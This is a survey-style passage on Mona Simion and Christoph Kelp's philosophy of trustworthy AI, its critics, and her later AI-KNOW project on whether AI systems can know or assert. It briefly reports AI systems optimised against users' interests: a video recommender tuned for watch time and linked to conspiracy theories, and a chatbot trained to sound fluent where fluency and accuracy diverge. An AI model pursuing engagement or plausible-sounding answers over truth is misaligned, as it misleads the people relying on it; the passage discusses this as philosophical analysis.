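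Katherine Hawley's account fits machines better, because it requires no particular motive. In her view, being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, by taking care over which ones to accept and then keeping them. Simion and Kelp extend this to AI by supposing that a system's design determines its commitments. They then imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest and most common tumours, or even makes it crash whenever it encounters one. The system does everything its design requires, so on the extended account it is as trustworthy as a system that finds those tumours.

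Hawley argues that people who avoid commitments they ought to have are already committed to taking them on, because they have become a friend or taken a job. A diagnostic system might similarly have commitments because of the kind of thing it is. Simion and Kelp answer that particular products have design plans, but the general kind "cancer-diagnosis system" has none, so the source of these commitments remains unexplained. They also point out that Hawley's account allows someone to be trustworthy by making hardly any commitments, so a self-driving car that refused every journey would count as trustworthy.

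Simion and Kelp constructed the design-based version of Hawley's view themselves, and a defender of Hawley could look for the commitments somewhere other than the design. A firm that sells hospitals a system for detecting cancer has surely committed itself to the system detecting common tumours. But the commitment is the firm's, so if the system missed them, we would have a reason to call the firm untrustworthy rather than the machine.

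### Obligations from functions

Simion and Kelp derive an AI system's obligations from its functions. An artefact's design function is what its designer intended it to do, even if it never does it, as with many objects in the Museum of Failed Inventions. Many artefacts also acquire an etiological function, which, like that of assertion, comes from past benefits rather than anyone's intentions. A knife has both, since its maker meant it to cut and earlier knives were useful for cutting. An AI system's functions set the standards for its working properly. Those standards are its obligations, and the system is trustworthy if its disposition to meet them is strong enough for the context.

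If the standards conflict, Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological one prevails, because what matters most in a thing with a function is that it fulfils the function reliably. An artefact that works as its designer intended may not do this, whereas the etiological standard is the way of working that reliably fulfils the function in normal conditions. They add that designers tend to adopt the etiological standard too, since when people discover a more reliable way for an artefact to do its job, later models use it.

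This gives the result they want for the faulty cancer system. The system meets its design obligations but fails its etiological ones, since systems of its type continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours. A normal system meets more of its obligations and is therefore more trustworthy.

The same reasoning is supposed to show which features belong on the list for a particular system. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, since people whose mortgage applications fail need to know why to improve their scores. Many of a medical system's workings need no explanation to patients, because the function of explanation is to produce understanding, and a layperson can gain little understanding of a complicated diagnosis however much is explained.

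The contrast does not clearly follow from the theory, though it is plausible. A feature generates an etiological obligation only if it is part of the way of working that kept the technology in existence. Lenders may well keep credit-scoring systems because the systems predict defaults, whether or not rejected applicants get an explanation. In that case the applicants' need for an explanation is a good reason to demand one, but the system's etiological function does not create an obligation to provide it. The medical example also covers only patients, and doctors could often use an explanation that their patients could not. Simion returned to the subject with Chris Willard-Kyle in "Trusting AI: Explainability vs. Trustworthiness", a chapter of *Communicating with AI*, edited by Herman Cappelen and Rachel Sterken.

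### Song on betrayal and networks

In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), Fei Song defends the requirement of goodwill. She grants that current AI systems have none, and proposes trusting the whole network around a system, including its designers, the company and the relevant institutions. The network is trustworthy if the technology is reliable and the people and organisations involved are trustworthy. She also objects that trust, unlike reliance, leaves us open to betrayal, so Simion and Kelp must accept that a machine can betray us.

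Kelp and Simion (2024) answered Song and the other three critics together in *Trustworthy AI*. The replies appeared online that December and in the journal's 2025 volume, with support from the Leverhulme grant and KnowledgeLab. On betrayal, they borrow an example from Hawley. John brings extra sandwiches to work every day, so his colleagues may *predict* that he will bring them tomorrow, but they may not expect it *of* him, because he has no duty to feed them. If betrayal means failing to do what is expected of one in this second sense, then AI systems can betray us, since we can tell from their functions what to expect of them. If machines cannot betray anyone, then people are mistaken when they say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old one. Kelp and Simion count this against Song's view.

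The first half of this reply covers too many cases. A shelf also has a function, and we may expect it to hold up a vase. By the same reasoning, the shelf that gave way betrayed its owner, and the standard example of mere reliance becomes an example of trust. Kelp and Simion could accept this, but then far fewer cases would count as mere reliance than philosophers of trust have usually thought.

Kelp and Simion also argue that we need a theory that can explain how trusting AI is rational, because AI systems are better than doctors at diagnosing some cancers and patients who distrust them will lose the benefit. This is a reason to want such a theory, but it does not show that the theory is true. Song's view can meet much of the same need, because a patient could accept the diagnosis out of trust in the hospital and the manufacturer. Kelp and Simion's better objection to Song is that a network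 of reliable tools and well-meaning people may still treat some groups unjustly, as in systemic racism. Such a network would still merit trust under Song's conditions.

In this reply, Kelp and Simion argue that trustworthiness does not by itself make trust permissible. If a joker surrounds everyone with misleading evidence that a perfectly trustworthy person is dishonest, nobody ought to trust that person. Simion and Willard-Kyle extend Simion's condition for believing testimony to trust in general, so that we may by default trust people to do whatever a norm in force requires of them. But their case depends on people generally complying with norms, which they do partly to avoid being honked at or snubbed. Such sanctions don't influence a diagnostic system, so a hospital would need some other ground for trusting it, such as test results, even if the system is in fact trustworthy.

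### Choi on duty and function

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Dong-yong Choi raises two difficulties, one about the link between trustworthiness and obligation and the other about the link between obligation and function. Choi first imagines two devices, A and B, that are equally disposed to navigate vehicles, though only A has an obligation to do so. B seems at least as trustworthy as A, and perhaps more so, because it navigates without being obliged to.

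Kelp and Simion reply with an example of two nurseries with identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker at the end of the week. Parents may prefer that nursery, but it is no more trustworthy than the other. If the difference is instead that one serves healthier food, that nursery seems more trustworthy, but only because feeding children well is already a moral and social norm for nurseries. They add that on most theories of going beyond duty, there is still some kind of obligation to do the extra thing.

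This works for nurseries, which already have many obligations, but it does not settle the case of the two devices. Since device B has no obligation to navigate, it cannot count as trustworthy at navigating under the theory, however well it navigates. Choi notes that a future general-purpose system might acquire new abilities by interacting with the world, without anyone having designed it to have them and before they had helped keep such systems in existence. Even if some of these abilities helped people in need, they would not count towards the system's trustworthiness under Kelp and Simion's theory.

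In Choi's second case, a bioengineer creates a person with a mind set on navigating vehicles, and she survives thanks to that skill. She has something like a design function and an etiological one, yet she has no obligation to spend her life navigating. Choi sees no reason why a satellite navigation system should be different. A positive attitude towards navigating well would at most make it rational for the system to navigate, which is weaker than an obligation. Choi also considers Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence. That law would oblige a robot to navigate only if its survival depended on navigating.

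Kelp and Simion answer that functions do not oblige a thing to fulfil them in all circumstances. A satellite navigation system that nobody installs violates no obligation, because it ought to guide people to their destinations only when it is working normally in normal conditions. This deals with idle devices, but Choi's navigator could be in perfect working order and in normal conditions, and she would still be free to do something else. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, is more willing to grant the step from functions to obligations. He argues that it commits us only to saying that a heart *should* pump blood, and that denying it would need explaining.

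Carter's reading is probably the best way to defend the account, but it leaves the account with a weaker notion of obligation. If an AI system's "obligation" is only a standard of proper working, it is much less than people usually mean when they say that someone has an obligation to them. A trustworthy system is then one that reliably does what it is for, which requires more than reliability alone because there must be a standard for the system to meet.

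### The video recommender

Carter's own objection is a dilemma. Some systems, such as those that identify tumours or faces, have the function of representing the world accurately, but many do not. The function of Google DeepMind's AlphaCode is to write useful programs, and the function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. If only accuracy-related functions generate the relevant obligations, AlphaCode cannot count as trustworthy, which seems too harsh. If every function does, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, even though research that Carter cites has linked it to the spread of conspiracy theories. Rune Nyrup also raises the second half of the dilemma.

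Kelp and Simion accept the second option and its consequence. A recommender that is maximally disposed to keep people watching is maximally trustworthy at keeping people watching. It is not trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, because that is not part of its function. They compare it with a trustworthy gang member, who promptly kills someone when the boss orders it. The killing is abhorrent, but his readiness to do it makes him more trustworthy as a gang member. They say moral norms govern whether and how *we* should use the recommender, and whether we should modify it, but have no bearing on how trustworthy it is.

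The reply is consistent, but it means accepting that a system can be fully trustworthy at its task and still be bad to use. It also weakens one of the original paper's strengths, its explanation of why justice and beneficence appear on official lists. Those features now belong there only if they are part of how the system properly fulfils its function, which may not be true of a system like the recommender. A regulator deciding which systems the public should accept would have to consider the moral question separately.

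Carter wanted to make the stronger claim that the recommender is *untrustworthy*, but it is doubtful that the theory supports this. In an example from *What is trustworthiness?* that Choi quotes, Ann usually buys her morning coffee at the local shop but has no obligation to, so the question of her trustworthiness does not arise. The recommender likewise has no obligation regarding conspiracy theories, so the question does not arise for it either. The context varies with the speaker, since viewers may care about accuracy while the company cares about advertising, but it can only select from obligations that the system already has.

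Nyrup agrees that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil obligations but gives those obligations a different source. AI systems increasingly play human-like roles in social practices, and in his view their obligations come from the norms that *should* govern those practices, roughly, the norms that would best allow a practice to achieve its overall social function. Kelp and Simion object that if a practice's social function is to recommend watchable videos, a recommender system may fulfil it perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Nyrup recognises that some practices serve unjust ends and suggests counting something as a social practice only if it lets people coordinate in ways that benefit everyone or hold one another appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that recommending videos might then not be a social practice at all, in which case it would impose no obligations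 on the system.

They also consider applying moral norms directly to anything that plays a human-like role in a social practice. This would condemn the recommender, but it would also impose moral duties on the machines that replaced factory workers, which they find implausible. Nyrup's approach may handle the recommender better than they allow. People also use video sites to find out about the world, and informing one another is a practice that can benefit everyone. If the recommender also takes part in that practice, it could have obligations there that it fails to meet. Nyrup would still need a way to decide which practices a system belongs to.

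### Systems without a history

A similar problem arises for Simion and Kelp when a system is too new to have benefited anyone. They allow such a system's obligations to come from its design function alone. The first cancer-diagnosis system ever built might, by design, crash when it encounters a simple tumour. No earlier system of its type has recognised tumours, so no etiological standard overrides the design, and their account counts the system as trustworthy. They objected to the commitment account for giving this same result.

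Simion and Kelp could avoid this problem by assigning the new system to an older type, such as diagnostic tests in general, which have a long record of benefiting patients. But any system belongs to many types, and they give no rule for choosing among them. A new chatbot might count as a reference work or as a form of entertainment, and its obligation to be accurate would depend on which type was chosen.

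Training could also be treated as a short history of success. Carter describes how developers adjust a diagnostic system during training to make its classifications more accurate, and then keep using it because it is accurate. But on this approach, a system's function would be to do whatever its training rewarded. In 2023, Carter described ChatGPT as optimised for fluent conversation, even where fluency and accuracy diverge. A chatbot trained that way could meet its obligations by sounding right, so calling it trustworthy would not assure users that its answers were true.

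## Oxford and the question whether AI can know, 2025 to 2026

Daily Nous gave Simion's starting date at Oxford as 1 January 2026, and she now runs KnowledgeLab from Exeter College. The University of Glasgow lists her as Affiliate Professor of Philosophy and Honorary Director of COGITO, which she had led with Kelp and Carter.

Simion also works on research policy. She is the ERC's Ambassador to the United Kingdom and Vice-Chair of the Young Academy of Europe. According to her home page, she reviewed the UNESCO Science Report in 2026. The Initiative for Science in Europe, an umbrella organisation of learned societies and research bodies that helped bring about the ERC, elected her to its executive committee for 2024 to 2027. She chairs its work on research careers, which sets out the conditions that researchers in Europe need.

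### A defence of changing concepts

Her first book since the move continues the work on conceptual engineering that she began in Oslo. In *Knowledge and Conceptual Engineering*, Simion and Kelp (2026) defend deliberately changing the concepts people think with. On AbeBooks, the publisher describes their approach as "wholeheartedly optimistic" because they hold that we can and should engineer concepts.

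Many philosophers doubt the first half, because what a word means depends on how a whole community uses it, and perhaps on facts about the world that nobody controls, so no individual can just decide to change it. Simion and Kelp had already replied in "Conceptual Innovation, Function First". In its abstract on PhilPeople, they claim that conceptual engineering is possible and "not even distinctively hard". Besides repairing or replacing old concepts, people can introduce new ones. Before the 1970s, for example, women had no common term for sexual harassment, and many found it hard to explain to others, or even to themselves, what was happening to them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this kind of disadvantage hermeneutical injustice, and it is one of the book's topics. On a function-first approach, we would judge the concept of sexual harassment by how well it does its job, which includes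 helping people recognise and report the behaviour.

The second half needs a separate defence, since people can also change concepts in ways that leave others worse informed. The book covers this danger under the heading of conceptual disinformation.

### What AI-KNOW asks

In October 2025, shortly before she left Glasgow, Simion gave the final keynote, "Artificial Epistemic Agency", at PhAI (2025), a conference on the philosophy of AI in Amsterdam. The phrase also describes the subject of her second large ERC project, "The Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence: A Foundational Framework", or AI-KNOW. Exeter College (2026) announced the award on 23 June 2026. It is an Advanced Grant, for established researchers, worth €2.5 million over five years. Work starts in April 2027 and runs to 2032. The project's research questions fall into four parts.

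The first part is about what separates an epistemic agent from a mere information processor. A thermometer gives accurate readings, but nobody thinks it knows how warm the room is. A chatbot connected to the thermometer can also report the temperature and explain why the room is so warm. The question is whether the chatbot knows these things or, like the thermometer, only processes information.

In "What Is Information?" (2025), Simion and Kelp explain information as possible knowledge. A signal carries the information that *p* if it is disposed to put someone who receives it in a position to know that *p*. A thermometer's reading carries information about the room because somebody could learn the temperature from it, although the thermometer knows nothing. On this account, handling a great deal of information does not by itself give a machine knowledge.

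Simion's usual appeal to functions does not settle the matter either, because thermometers also have the function of generating knowledge, but only in the people who read them. A criterion for artificial agents would have to specify when a system generates knowledge of its own, and so, presumably, when a machine has beliefs. Simion cannot simply restrict knowledge to individual human minds, because she holds that groups can know things. But a committee consists of people who already know things, so her view of groups does not easily extend to machines.

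### Can a chatbot assert what it does not know?

The project's second part is about what it takes for an AI system to know or understand something. If a program produces a correct proof, we can ask whether it knows that the theorem is true and whether it understands why. This part also covers "constative" speech acts, which put forward a claim, and so the question whether a chatbot ever really asserts anything. Other speakers in Amsterdam were working on related questions, and two of the talks were titled "Botspeech? Bullshit!" and "Chat GPT is still bullshit". "Bullshit" is a technical term here, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech that someone produces without caring whether it is true.

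Whether chatbots can know things matters for Simion's own theory of assertion. If they can assert things but cannot know them, then under the two norms in *Sharing Knowledge* an accurate chatbot could make good assertions but never permissible ones.

Kelp and Simion's argument for the knowledge norm relied on treating cases like the teacher who does not believe the lesson as rare among human speakers. If many people now regularly learn things from systems that know nothing, that argument no longer supports applying the norm to those systems. Simion could avoid this problem by holding that chatbots do know things, that they do not assert, or that nobody gains knowledge from their answers. AI-KNOW's questions do not rule out any of these positions. Glasgow's list of her publications up to July 2026 includes work on trusting AI, but no paper on whether AI can know.

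### Disagreement, and uses in practice

The third part deals with when to trust AI outputs, how to respond when one disagrees with them, and how people and AI should work together in science. For example, a radiologist might see no tumour on a scan when a diagnostic system reports one. KnowledgeLab's general advice is that each side in a disagreement should try to move closer to knowledge, but it is unclear from this whether the radiologist should give way. According to the project's description on CORDIS, AI systems already diagnose diseases more accurately than doctors do. That is a reason to defer to the system, though she may have information about this patient that it lacks.

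KnowledgeLab's duty to believe testimony does not by itself decide the case, because the radiologist has looked at the scan herself and what she saw counts against the system's report. She would also first have to establish that the output is testimony and not just another instrument reading.

The fourth part applies the theory to courts, medicine, education and the tracking of disinformation. For example, a court may have to decide whether a face-recognition match can help convict a defendant when nobody can explain how the system produced it. Simion draws on her earlier views about how much a medical system must explain to patients and about the limits of fact-checking.

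The main question in CORDIS's description is whether AI systems are instruments or genuine knowers, but its closing references to "our new epistemic collaborators" and "their agency as knowledge-seekers and sharers" presuppose that they are knowers. These phrases are weak evidence of what Simion will conclude, because the description only summarises a funded proposal and gives no argument for them.

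### Beliefs that are true by luck

Another question in the project is whether people can get knowledge from AI at all. According to the project description, beliefs based on AI testimony may be "at best luckily true" because of "the modal closeness of catastrophic error".

"Modal" here refers to what could have happened. An error is modally close if only a small change in the situation would have brought it about. The standard illustration is a clock that stopped at four. Someone who happens to look at it at exactly four o'clock forms a true belief about the time, but she does not know the time, because the clock would have misled her if she had looked ten minutes later. Many epistemologists use cases like this to support a *safety* condition on knowledge:

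S knows that *p* only if S could not easily have formed a false belief by the same method.

Now suppose a nurse asks an AI system whether a patient can take two drugs together. The system correctly answers that the combination can cause dangerous bleeding, and she believes it. But the system would have called the combination safe if she had typed one drug's brand name instead of its generic name, as she easily might have. Her belief is true only because she used the generic name, and she had no reason to think that mattered. By the safety condition, she does not know that the combination is dangerous.

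High overall accuracy would not change this. Suppose two systems each answer 990 out of 1,000 test questions correctly. The first system's ten errors all occur on slight rewordings of the nurse's question. The second system's errors all concern drugs that her hospital never uses, and it answers her question correctly however she phrases it. Only the second can give her knowledge about this combination. Their average scores are the same, so someone would have to test many versions of the same question to find out which system she is using.

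The role of "catastrophic" is less clear. If it refers to the consequences of a mistake, such as the patient's death, it fits badly with *Shifty Speech and Independent Thought*, where Simion argues that whether someone knows something does not depend on the stakes. By that argument, a nurse with the second system knows that the combination is dangerous, even though prudence may require her to ask a pharmacist too. A catastrophic error might instead be an answer that is wildly wrong, such as a legal citation to a case that never took place rather than one with the wrong date. Simion could accept this reading without giving up her earlier view, because it concerns how far the answer is from the truth, not the consequences of the mistake.

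On either reading, the worry depends on how AI systems compare with people. Human experts also misread questions and make serious mistakes, and we still think we learn from them. A safety condition strict enough to rule out all knowledge from AI might also rule out most knowledge from doctors and teachers. So a sceptic about AI testimony would have to show that serious errors could more easily happen when we ask an AI system than when we ask a competent person. Whether that is true probably varies a good deal between systems, and between subjects for the same system.

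### Personal stories, brain devices and a book on AI

Two smaller projects run from 2026 to 2028. The first, on AI and personal testimony, has about £400,000 from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, and SSHRC, its Canadian counterpart for the social sciences and humanities. Simion leads it with Maria Antoniak, a computer scientist at Colorado, and Laura Sikstrom, a medical anthropologist at Toronto. They ask which part of a personal story must stay the same for the story to remain the speaker's own. If an AI system turns a patient's angry, hesitant account of an illness into a tidy summary, the summary may keep every fact but lose something the patient meant to convey. The team plans to turn ideas such as "narrative fidelity" into design targets that developers can measure. It will also use AI-altered stories as evidence for theories of testimony, since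 generative AI can now change stories in controlled ways and in large numbers.

The other project, MindTech, applies ethics and epistemology to neurotechnology. Carter leads it, with Simion, Kelp and Emma Gordon among the co-investigators, alongside neuroscientists and a physicist from Glasgow. UKRI has provided £1 million. According to Simion, the group studies how combining silicon-based and neural computing affects human thinking, and what problems arise from devices that repair or enhance the brain. A version of AI-KNOW's first question might arise here too, because if an implant supplies the answer to a question, it may be unclear whether the person knew it.

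Simion and Kelp are also writing *Knowledge and Artificial Intelligence* for Cambridge Elements, Cambridge University Press's series of short books. Exeter College listed it as forthcoming in June 2026, and it was still missing from Glasgow's list of Simion's publications on 10 July. Her home page says she is currently working on it.
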